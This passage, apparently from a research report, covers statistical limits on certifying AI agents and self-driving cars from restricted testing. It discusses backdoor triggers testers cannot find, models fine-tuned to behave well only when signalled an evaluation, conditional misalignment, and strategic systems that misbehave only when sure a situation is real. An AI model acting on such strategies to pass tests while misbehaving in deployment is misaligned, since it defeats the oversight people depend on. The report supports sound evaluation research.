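The right-hand side works like a budget. Suppose a pessimist wants to make *Q* as large as the clean record allows. Raising *q*ᵢ by a small amount uses up *n*ᵢ times that amount of the budget and adds *p*ᵢ times that amount to *Q*. The pessimist therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the largest ratio of use to tests, and the bound is

*Q* ≤ maxᵢ (*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) × ln(1/α).

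If *p̂*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*N* is the share of tests that class *i* received, this equals the zero-failure bound multiplied by a scale factor

*S* = maxᵢ (*p*ᵢ/*p̂*ᵢ).

When the two profiles match, *S* is 1 and the ordinary rule applies. Otherwise, the class whose share has grown by the largest factor since testing determines the result.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes. Class three's share of demands then rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, and class five's share falls by ten percentage points. The last column below gives the 95% bound from assigning the whole budget to each class in turn.

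| Class | Tests passed | Share of tests | Share of later use | Bound from this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0008 |

Before the change, the record supported a failure probability of about 0.001. Afterwards it supports a probability of 0.051, 51 times as high. The 3,000 tests now provide about as much evidence as 59 tests in the right proportions. The formula somewhat overestimates the probability for a class with so few tests, and an exact calculation gives 0.040, or one failure in 25 demands.

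Six tests can't rule out that the system fails on more than a third of class-three demands, which are no longer rare. The system may still be no worse than before, and its true failure rate could even have fallen.

The testers can repair this loss with just 300 more clean tests in class three. That makes 306, and the bound for this change returns to 0.102/306 × 3.0, or about 0.001. But they need to know which class will grow. If any one of the five might gain ten points, the same 300 tests leave a worst case of about 0.0023, because growth in class one now raises the bound most. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the original bound whichever class grows.

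### The same sum for an agent

An agent can easily end up in this system's position. Suppose a company tests a customer-support agent on 3,000 requests while a filter blocks nearly all outgoing messages. Only six messages get through, all harmless. Half of the tasks end with an internal note, often because the agent could not write to the customer. The company then removes the filter. The agent now sends messages in 10.2% of tasks, and the share ending with an internal note falls to 40%. If the other classes stay the same, the numbers are those in the table. The company can now claim only that there is at most one dangerous error in 25 tasks, instead of at most one in 1,000.

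To strengthen its evidence, the company could let the agent send 300 messages to accounts that the company controls. It could also review the messages that the filter blocked and judge whether each would have done harm if sent. Together, these could provide hundreds of tests of what the agent writes to customers, but they would not test what it does when a customer replies.

If the filter had blocked every message, class three would have no tests at all. Raising *q*₃ then costs nothing, so the pessimist can set it to 1, meaning certain failure, and still have the whole budget to spend elsewhere. The class adds its full share of use to the bound:

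*Q* ≤ 0.102 + 0.001 = 0.103.

Three million more tests in the other four classes would reduce the second term almost to zero but would not change the first. The first few tests in an untested class are therefore very valuable. Six tests without a failure would reduce the bound from about 0.10 to 0.04, and 30 would reduce it to about 0.01.

As long as a software filter successfully blocks outgoing messages, their failure probability in this calculation is zero, and the company needs no tests to know that. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses formal proof in a similar way. If a proof excludes failure for all but a share *w* of demands, testers need to sample only that share, and the number of samples falls roughly in proportion to *w*. But the filter's guarantee ends when the filter is removed, and the company then has no evidence about outgoing messages, which had been the best-supported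 class.

Testers who don't know what the later mix of classes will be can get some protection by running at least five tests in every class, however rare, as Bishop and Povyakalo suggest. For 50 rare classes, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. But five tests in 4,600 are enough only for a class that makes up no more than about 0.1% of later use, so this protects only against small changes in the mix. If any class might come to make up nearly all of use, every class needs about 4,600 tests of its own.

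All of this assumes that *q*ᵢ stays the same when the mix changes. It will not if the agent behaves differently because it recognizes a test, or if a class is too broad. For example, the class "outgoing messages" might cover routine replies during testing and angry disputes about refunds afterwards.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

The zero-failure rule uses only the test results. A company usually has other reasons to trust a system, such as a careful design or a simple backup that can stop the car. Bayesian inference can include them. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives how likely each possible failure probability is before the test, and then updates it with the results. When the results contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify every detail of their prior.

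In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to defend one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below this target." The method then gives the least favourable answer across all priors that fit those beliefs.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to the RAND problem. If an assessor is 90% sure before any road test that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the car needs 476 million miles. RAND's figure is 275 million, so prior belief can lower or raise the requirement by about 200 million miles. The comparison is loose, because Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true and RAND's confidence level is not.

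The same method can apply evidence from one setting to another. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles in City A and the company wants to make the same claim for City B. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs no new miles there. If the assessor is 99% sure, the company needs about 19 million. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in City A. The figure is higher partly because the assessor has a strong prior belief about the car's safety in City A but none specifically about City B.

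A longer clean record in City A at first strengthens the case that the car is safe in City B, but eventually weakens it. Zhao and colleagues call a very long clean record "too good to be true". As the record grows, the car is increasingly likely to be almost perfect in City A, and the least favourable prior combines that possibility with the car being unsafe in City B, which a record in City A cannot rule out.

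### The price of "no worse than"

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply conservative Bayesian inference to a change of season. A car has driven in a city through the winter without a failure, and the company wants to make a claim about summer driving. They assume that summer is "no worse than" winter, meaning that the failure probability per driving scenario is no higher. This is a bridge assumption, a premise that links tested situations to untested ones and that the tests do not establish.

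The example has four parameters:

- The claim is that the failure probability in summer is at most 0.001.
- The reference level for prior belief is 0.0001, ten times stricter than the claim.
- The assessor is 80% sure, for each season separately, that the failure probability is below this reference level.
- The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter.

The last figure is based on the observation that adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

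With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have done the same, so on average a winter scenario adds roughly an eighth as much as a summer one. Each further winter scenario adds less, because winter driving cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

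The winter record would count for much more under Bishop and Povyakalo's bound. If "adverse" and "ordinary" were the only two classes, the share of ordinary scenarios would rise from 86% in winter to 91% in summer. That gives a scale factor of 1.06, so 1,000 winter scenarios would count as about 945 summer ones. The two results measure different kinds of confidence, but most of the gap comes from their assumptions. The bound requires certainty that rainy scenarios are equally dangerous in both seasons and that the same is true of dry ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume only a 90% chance that summer is no worse overall.

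The paper gives no formula for getting from 14% and 9% to a confidence of 90%, and leaves a firmer link to future work. The 90% is a debatable judgment, because summer may bring less rain but more cyclists and low evening sun, which the car rarely met in winter. The paper also omits the proof of its theorem, referring readers to similar proofs in earlier papers.

A bigger difficulty is that the method depends on confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and lifting a restriction usually makes them harder. Going from winter to summer makes driving easier, but few assessors could say with 90% confidence that conditions are no worse after removing a safety driver, opening a sandbox or extending a taxi's hours into the night. Without that confidence, the method has little to offer. In Zhao and colleagues' version, an assessor who is 90% sure about the car's safety in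 City A but no more than 10% sure that City B is no worse gets a guaranteed confidence of zero, however many miles the car drives without failure in either city. That assessor would do better to assess City B from scratch.

The premise can still hold when, for example, the developer removes a spending cap that the agent never approached or noticed. A developer can also make the premise hold by testing in harder conditions than it plans to allow. The taxi company could run supervised cars between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. before offering unsupervised service until midnight, but it would still have to account for the missing supervisor.

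### Confidence bootstrapping

Many developers lift restrictions through a staged release, which widens access, autonomy or operating conditions in steps, with a review before each one. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) examine how much a developer can justify attempting after each safe stage. They assess the probability of completing a stated period without a mishap, rather than trying to prove a tiny failure rate.

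In their simplest model, the assessor has a prior probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design fault and will therefore never cause a mishap. Otherwise it has a fault of unknown frequency. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. If the next stage is *k* times as long as all past operation, the chance of completing it safely is at least

min over *x* of [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

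The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in the next stage. With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the minimum is 94%. Two safe months in a pilot with a fixed number of vehicles would therefore support about ten more months of operation. If those months are also safe, the same calculation supports another five years.

The assessor had most of this confidence at the start. With *P* = 0.9, the chance of safe operation never falls below 90%, however long the next stage is. For an assessor who starts at 50% and wants 95% confidence, *k* is only 0.2, so two safe months support about 12 more days. Bishop and colleagues note that people can trust even expensively verified systems too much. The early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start.

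A growing fleet uses up the safe period faster because more vehicles share it. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the multiplier in calendar time is √(*k* + 1) − 1. For *k* = 5 this is 1.45, so one year of safe operation supports about another year and a half. Opening a second, identical factory shortens the period further for a while.

The model assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. It therefore supports expansion under the same conditions, such as more cars on the same streets or more users bringing the same mix of tasks, but not removing the safety driver or adding a new tool. Staged releases often combine such changes with growth in numbers. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a developer could still use the earlier record after a change by showing convincingly that the change does not reduce safety, which again relies on the "no worse than" premise.

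Bishop and colleagues think the model suits vehicles with simple, limited jobs, such as a heavy truck in an open-face mine, where a simple safety monitor might plausibly have no dangerous faults. A consumer car on public roads may have faults that rarely matter, so the model can cover only short periods early in its use, and frequent software updates interrupt even those. A single mishap also removes all the confidence gained, because it proves that the system has a fault. They consider this a reasonable response to an early accident, but the method cannot support confidence in a large fleet that will eventually have some accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

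### What the records need to include

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how much detail a record needs. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car's plan. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, and others record only that the monitor failed.

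Leaving out the type of failure makes no difference to the result if there are no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after one. In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions, and the assessor wants to know how many more would restore 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and can justify a minimum rate for each type, needs about 10 trillion. One who knows only that a failure occurred calculates about a thousandth of that, which is far too optimistic for a supposedly conservative answer. An assessor who knows the type but cannot justify those minimum rates can never recover the lost confidence, because a good monitor might never make that kind of mistake.

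Interventions make the record harder to interpret. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct what the car would have done from data logged before the intervention, sometimes by simulating how other road users would have reacted, in which case the answer depends on the simulation. To judge an agent's rejected actions in the same way, a company has to save each one with the state of the system at that moment.

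Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. More failure-free operation raises confidence at first, but if any doubt about independence remains, a long enough failure-free run lowers it, and in the limit the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. An unreliable system can run for a very long time without failing if it stays in conditions that suit it, and a geofence or a sandbox can keep it in such conditions for the whole test.

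## When passing every restricted test settles nothing

The bound in the last section assumes that an agent with 5,000 clean runs elsewhere always fails in a class of situations that the tests never produced. *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) shows that good behaviour in the tests cannot rule out even this pessimistic case without a further premise. The argument compares two agents that are indistinguishable in the tests.

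The support of a test is the set of situations that it has some chance of producing. The maintenance agent's sandbox refuses every outside connection, so situations in which a connection has succeeded lie outside the support. Call this set *B*. Now imagine two policies, or rules for what the agent does in each situation:

- The safe policy sometimes tries to connect. When a connection succeeds, it downloads only what the task needs.
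- The unsafe policy copies the safe one in every situation the sandbox can produce, and tries to connect equally often. When a connection succeeds, it uploads customer data.

Each possible test record is as likely under one policy as under the other. The company's verdict depends only on the record, so whatever rule it uses, it approves both policies equally often. If it would pass the safe agent 99% of the time, it would also pass the unsafe one 99% of the time. Running a million more tasks would not change this. A log of attempted connections might expose an agent that was merely careless, but it would not help distinguish these two policies.

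The argument holds only if *B* comes up often enough in live use to break the safety claim and the company has no grounds for ruling out the unsafe policy in advance. The second condition is more open to dispute, since the company may well have reasons to think that its agent doesn't follow such a policy.

If *B* is rare but reachable in testing, the tests can eventually tell the two policies apart. Suppose each episode (one complete run of the test) reaches *B* with probability ε. Liu shows that detecting the unsafe policy with a fixed probability requires a number of episodes at least proportional to 1/ε.

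### How large the error can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong a tester can go in the rare case. A trigger is a situation in which an unsafe model behaves differently from a safe one. Triggers have probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who lives in a snowy region. Let *L* be the extra harm that the unsafe model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester runs *m* independent random tests and then estimates the model's average harm in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

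(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

The proof has three main steps:

1. A single test hits a trigger with probability at most ε, so all *m* tests miss with probability at least (1 − ε)^*m*. In that case both models leave the same record.
2. The models' true levels of harm differ by at least δ*L*, so any single estimate is wrong by at least δ*L*/2 for one of them.
3. If the two models were equally likely to begin with, the tester faces that one half the time, which gives an average error of at least δ*L*/4.

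Suppose that triggers make up one in 100,000 test situations but half of live ones, and that the unsafe model does the maximum harm on each. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5 and *L* = 1. After 10,000 tests the expected error is at least

0.125 × (0.99999)^10,000 ≈ 0.11.

The safe model's average harm might be 0 and the unsafe model's 0.5, so an error of 0.11 is large. The tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to hit at least one trigger with probability 1 − η, or about 300,000 tests for a probability of 95%. This assumes the unsafe model misbehaves on every trigger. If it misbehaves on only one in ten, the tester needs about three million.

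The bound applies to testers who keep drawing from the same distribution. A car company that thinks of snow can go and drive in it, so the bound is most worrying for triggers that nobody has thought of.

Testers of AI models often choose each test based on earlier answers. For this kind of testing, Srivastava proves a different lower bound, (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε). With the same numbers, this is about two millionths, which is negligible. In the proof, triggers lie at random among all possible inputs, so no choice of test is better than any other, and live use also meets a trigger with an average probability of only ε. The result shows that choosing tests cleverly cannot find such triggers any faster, but it does not show that they become common once the restrictions are lifted.

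Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but that testers have almost no chance of finding. Each trigger is a matching pair of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce on demand. Testers lack the key, but a live environment that has it can send a pair every time, so δ = 1. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on testers being unable to run the calculation that the model uses to check a pair. The construction represents a deliberately planted backdoor reasonably well, but it poorly represents an unplanned change in conditions, such as a car encountering snow.

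### Whether the evidence settles the decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn the same idea into a check that a tester can apply to any benchmark. Let *E*(*s*) be the evidence that the benchmark records about a candidate *s*, and *D*(*s*) the correct decision about it. The benchmark is complete for that decision if some rule φ gives

*D*(*s*) = φ(*E*(*s*)) for every candidate *s*.

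Test evidence can settle a decision only if any two candidates with the same evidence call for the same decision. Liu's two policies fail this condition because their test records are the same, but the company should deploy only one of them. The tester needs a new measurement or a new premise, because even a better scoring formula would give both policies the same score.

Mansouri and Arai tried the check on public scientific data, including Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests on chemical compounds. They used seven of the tests as the benchmark and supposed that the decision depended on another test, of a stress response involving the protein p53. In 97.9% of cases, compounds with identical results on the seven tests included both positives and negatives on the p53 test, so the benchmark could not logically settle the decision. Yet a policy of following the majority among similar compounds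 gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of compounds.

The majority policy can also do much worse. In JARVIS, a materials database, Mansouri and Arai used predictions of formation energy to make a decision that depended on a different property, the band gap, and the policy was wrong for 20.3% of materials. They then ordered the missing measurement whenever the evidence left the answer open, which cut the errors to 0.027% in Tox21 and 0.128% in JARVIS. But they had to order it for more than 97% of candidates in both datasets. In Tox21, ordering that many measurements is worthwhile only if each one costs less than about 1.2% as much as a wrong decision. A chemist screening thousands of compounds might reasonably accept the errors, but a company whose agent could leak customer data might not.

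### Premises that can close the gap

Liu names three kinds of bridge assumption that can let test results support a claim about deployment: wider test coverage, limits on how the system can vary, and trusted evidence other than behaviour.

The most direct remedy is to widen the range of situations the tests can produce. The company could let the agent connect to a company-controlled copy of the internet and watch what it sends. The new tests should produce the dangerous situations often, not just make them possible. If they raise ε, the chance that a test produces such a situation, from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of detection falls from about 300,000 to about 300. But somebody has to think of the right situations, and the copy may still differ from the real internet in a way that affects the agent's behavior.

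A limit on how the system can vary excludes some of the unsafe policies in advance. The "no worse than" premise in the last section was one such limit. Mansouri and Arai show how much a limit can help in a simulation where candidates are acceptable if *y* = *b* + 0.9*h* is above 0.4. The benchmark measures *b* but not *h*. For a candidate with *b* = 0.5, if *h* could be anything from −1.2 to 1.2, *y* lies between −0.58 and 1.58, so the candidate could be acceptable or unacceptable. If we add the premise that *h* is always within 0.12 of sin(π*b*), which is 1 for this candidate, *y* lies between 1.29 and 1.51, and the candidate is acceptable. Across all candidates, the premise raised the share that the evidence could settle from 16.1% to 97.0%, with no mistakes.

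The simulation produced no mistakes because the researchers had built it to obey the premise. If the premise had been false, they could have approved bad candidates with complete confidence, and the measurements of *b* would not have revealed the problem. A company can sometimes make such a premise true by design, for instance by routing all the agent's connections through a program that hides whether the server is real, so that the agent cannot use the server's address to decide how to behave. The agent might still find other clues in the replies.

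Evidence from inside the model could separate two policies that behave identically in the tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Srivastava gives a formula for using such a detector. If it catches a share α₁ of triggers, correctly clears a share α₀ of other situations, and flags a share *q* of live situations, then the share of live situations that are triggers is

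*p* = (*q* − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1).

With α₁ = 0.95 and α₀ = 0.99, a detector that flags 10.4% of live situations implies that 10% are triggers. But α₁ and α₀ usually come from tests, and the detector may be less accurate in live use. If it catches only half of the live triggers, the same 10.4% implies that about 19% of situations are triggers. The company would then need a reason to believe that the detector's accuracy in tests carries over to live use. This is the original problem again, though perhaps in an easier form. Seth and Sankarapu add that the probes required access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside auditors usually lack. They conclude that methods for interpreting a model's internals are necessary for the most serious safety claims, but not yet mature enough to support them alone.

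Some premises concern the environment, and nobody can check them until the system is running in it. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proposes verifying a program under stated assumptions before deployment, then running a monitor that raises an alarm when the live environment breaks one. The software library between the program and the outside world may change the format of an input, so the monitor and the original assumption may describe the same event differently. Engineers therefore also have to verify that an alarm corresponds to a real breach. Monitoring suits a premise such as "the agent contacts only these twenty servers", but it can't confirm that the agent will behave well when it contacts a new one.

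Whichever premises a developer uses, the safety claim should list them alongside its scope, as Bhardwaj and colleagues require of any certificate.

### How likely the worst case is

All these impossibility results concern the worst system that the assumptions allow. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way, and Liu accepts that behavioural tests are useful for debugging and for estimating risk within the tested distribution. Kaur calculates how informative a clean result can be in more ordinary cases. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. If none of 520 test prompts produces harmful output, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

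A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones needs far fewer trials. If an attack elicits harmful behavior from unsafe models 90% of the time and from safe ones 10% of the time, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Liu's two policies are the extreme case, in which a clean result does not change the odds. Whether real models come close to this depends on how training shapes them.

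In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and behave differently in equivalent prompts without the signal. This proves only that a model can behave this way, since the training aimed to produce that behaviour.

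Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced a similar pattern without aiming for it so directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless conversation. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. It gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, less than 0.4% of the time. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. With the coding instruction, this model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, but that was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

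Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial. It is also milder than Liu's worst case, because the trigger was easy to reach and resembled the bad training data. A tester who knew that data could guess where to look, but one who had only the standard questions would have passed the model.

There is some evidence that training tends to avoid such narrow faults. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful examples from a single field. The models could learn to misbehave in that field alone, but general misbehaviour was a more stable and efficient way to fit the examples. A post on the same research, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that the researchers kept the fault narrow with an extra penalty on changes in the model's behaviour, and that the fault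 spread when they removed the penalty and continued training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong run that fitted the harmful examples equally well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. A fault that spreads is more likely to appear somewhere in the support, where testers can find it.

Building a safety claim on this tendency would be risky. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the spread of misbehaviour is sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct its models almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. Dubiński and colleagues' results also suggest one way the tendency could fail in practice. Their harmless conversations probably had much the same effect as Soligo and colleagues' penalty, teaching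 the model to behave well in ordinary conversation without removing the fault elsewhere. Developers do a great deal of this kind of training.

The worst case is therefore more likely when safety training closely resembles the safety tests, because the training can remove bad behaviour from the tested situations and leave it in others. It is also more likely when live use contains an obvious cue that the tests lack, or when someone has had the chance to plant a backdoor. It is less likely when the testers choose situations independently of the training data, or when the system is simple enough to inspect. Engineers can read a short control program and check that it has no special branch for a situation the tests missed, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model. *the limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that readers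 who "know" the worst case does not apply to current models should ask how they know. An answer based only on the models having passed their tests is circular.

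## The argument that a safe test cannot fully resemble a dangerous deployment

Testers can often close a gap in their tests by staging the situations they missed, as a car company does when it goes and drives in snow. But some situations would give the system a chance to do serious harm, and nobody can responsibly stage those with a system that might take the chance. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, discusses this move from safe tests to dangerous use. "Dangerous" here describes the setting, not the system. The argument has four premises:

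1. A test of a system that nobody yet trusts must limit the harm it can do.
2. Useful deployment must give the system some power to affect the world, and so some power to do harm.
3. A capable system may notice which kind of setting it is in.
4. Its behaviour may depend on what it notices.

Good behaviour in the test may therefore depend on the limit, and more tests under the same limit cannot show whether it does. The premises about noticing and behaviour cover only what could happen, so the argument does not show how likely a system is to behave worse in use. It adds to Liu's result by giving a reason why testers cannot always widen their tests to include the missing situations.

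Testers can limit harm without limiting what the system may do. The maintenance agent can delete every record in a copied database, and the command and the response can look just as they would on the live one. The testers only have to fake the consequences, and the agent may finish a short task before any would appear. On a longer task, a real deletion would lead to error reports and customer complaints, all of which the testers would have to invent.

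A test can even be less restricted than ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models with open internet access and with the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity switched off, to see what a capable attacker could do with them. The public does not get the models in this form. The safety of such tests depends on the testers' own containment. In October 2026, AISI described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

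### Where the argument comes from

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022) contains an earlier version of this argument. It lists 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, to be lethal. In item 10 of the edition published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that developers have to train a system in safe conditions, because they cannot let it attempt lethal things and correct it whenever it kills someone. Its good behaviour must then carry over "across a big distributional shift to dangerous conditions".

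Yudkowsky gives further reasons why testing differs from dangerous deployment. Training usually has to be cheap as well as safe, because developers need a very large number of attempts (item 11). Some problems may first appear in fully dangerous settings, because they arise only when a system has a real option to overpower its operators (item 14). He considers the difference so serious because there is no second attempt if the first failure at a dangerous level kills everyone (item 3).

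In item 13, Yudkowsky considers an obvious remedy, producing the later problems early in a laboratory. This helps to the extent that researchers predict all of the problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work in the real case. He writes that this "sounds possibly kinda hard".

The list combines a move to more dangerous conditions with a move to a more intelligent system, but a company can often make one change without the other. When the company lifts the limits on its maintenance agent, it is still using the model it tested. There is then less reason to worry that greater intelligence will bring new problems, though item 10 still applies.

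Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need a system to reject catastrophic options, but they cannot test this directly, because the test would have to give the system a catastrophic option. Carlsmith thinks this might not be so hard to deal with on its own. You can be confident that your best friend wouldn't kill you given the chance, even if they have never had one, and the moon landing shows that engineers sometimes get a complex task right on the first safety-critical try. A further reason is that the system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive.

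Carlsmith thinks further difficulties with advanced AI make the problem hard. Even on safe inputs, testers may be unable to judge whether behaviour is good, or to produce good behaviour when they can judge it. The system may be working against their efforts, and they cannot read its internal workings well. They also cannot test it on some inputs, such as tasks that take many months. Safe settings for testing become scarcer as systems improve, because a system that is very good at hacking or manipulation is dangerous in more settings.

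### Why it is hard to measure what a model recognizes

If a model cannot tell a test from real use, the third premise fails. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) surveys evidence that frontier models can sometimes tell the difference. Measuring this ability directly requires observing the model in real use, which a developer does not want to allow until it has the result.

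Suppose researchers build a mock test and a mock deployment and compare the model's behavior in each. Both are tests, since neither can let the model do real harm. If the model behaves the same way in both, it may be unable to recognize real use, or it may have correctly recognized both as tests. Probes of the model's internal activity have the same problem, since they too need to be checked against real use.

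Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, got closer by comparing their simulations with real deployment data. They tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. None of the models could reliably distinguish records of the simulated work from records of real work. This is useful evidence, but a model that can't reliably tell them apart may still recognize a few settings with confidence, and a few may be enough to make the test results misleading.

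### Recognizing real use

Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluations must allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. A later post by Kovařík and co-authors, *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* (2026), separates two kinds of recognition. If *o* is what the model observes, it can be nearly sure that it is in a test when

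P(*o* | deployment) ≈ 0,

and nearly sure that it is in real use when

P(*o* | test) ≈ 0.

If a system behaves badly except when it recognizes a test, it has to recognize almost every test to pass. If it misses 1% of 1,000 tests, the testers see about ten failures. If a system instead behaves badly only when it is sure that the situation is real, it passes all 1,000 tests even if it never identifies one as a test, and even if it can identify only 1% of high-stakes real situations as real. More realistic tests would expose the first system but not the second.

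Even perfectly realistic tests can miss rare failures. A system that misbehaves at random in one in 10,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. In a million real interactions, it would misbehave about 100 times.

The post concedes that the line between testing and deployment is blurred, since developers may monitor and retrain a live system and some tests affect real users. A strategic system's choices should depend on what an action would achieve and what it would risk. A commenter on the post worries that measuring "deployment awareness" could create false confidence. Researchers might show that a model cannot recognize deployment in general, when its behaviour actually depends on a narrower feature, such as whether anyone is monitoring it.

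### What a convincing test would cost

Another post by Kovařík and co-authors, *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* (2026), argues that the recognizable situations will often be the most important ones. Asking a model a hypothetical question about seizing power takes a tester about a minute. A convincing copy of an AI company's research environment would need a huge volume of documents, data and messages that are consistent with one another and with what the model learned in training. Each added detail can conflict with all the others, so the difficulty probably grows faster than the size of the scenario. Important tasks tend to need a lot of real information, so the settings where failure would be worst are the hardest to copy.

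The post does not formally prove this conjecture. It considers only a system that is capable, strategic, informed about how its developers work, and misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with theirs. It does not argue that such systems are likely. It concludes that if one existed, passing tests before deployment would by itself provide no assurance about what the system would do with a real chance to seize power.

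Restricting only the test can backfire. If an agent never has internet access in high-stakes tests but always has it in deployment, it can tell from the connection that the situation is real. Kovařík and co-authors suggest applying the same limits in both. A developer could keep the agent offline permanently, give it only the information each task requires, or reduce a live camera's picture to the resolution that testers can fake. The test evidence then still applies in deployment because the restrictions stay in place. But they also make the system less useful. For example, an agent cannot prepare a tax return without knowing the client's income. Kovařík and co-authors expect that developers under time pressure would give the agent whatever it asked for.

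### Whether danger grows by degrees

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. He said researchers can study small-scale versions of the failures they fear and find out which methods work. Yudkowsky accepts in the list that weaker systems can supply "all sorts of information" beforehand, so the two disagree over how much of that information will still apply on the critical try.

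Carlsmith suggests studying comparable transitions from one set of safe inputs to another, to learn how behaviour changes when conditions change. A successful first move to dangerous inputs would also be meaningful evidence that the developer's approach works, though each later move to new dangerous inputs brings its own risk.

This reply is most persuasive if danger grows by degrees, so that each step closely resembles the last. Suppose the company raises its agent's spending cap from $20 to $20,480 by doubling it ten times, with a long review at each step. Suppose too that the agent starts to misuse money once it can spend more than $1,000, a threshold nobody knows. The company finds out when the cap reaches $1,280, and loses at most that much on the first bad task. If it had gone straight to $20,480, it could have lost 16 times as much. Doubling limits the first loss to twice the threshold,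 whatever the threshold is, and no test has to resemble the final setting.

The calculation assumes that the agent misuses money soon after it can, and that the company notices and can afford the loss. Gradual steps would do much less to expose a system whose behaviour changes only when the opportunity is very large. Some powers also can't be granted gradually, since a credential either lets the agent delete the backups or does not.

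### Using people to estimate what a model could recognize
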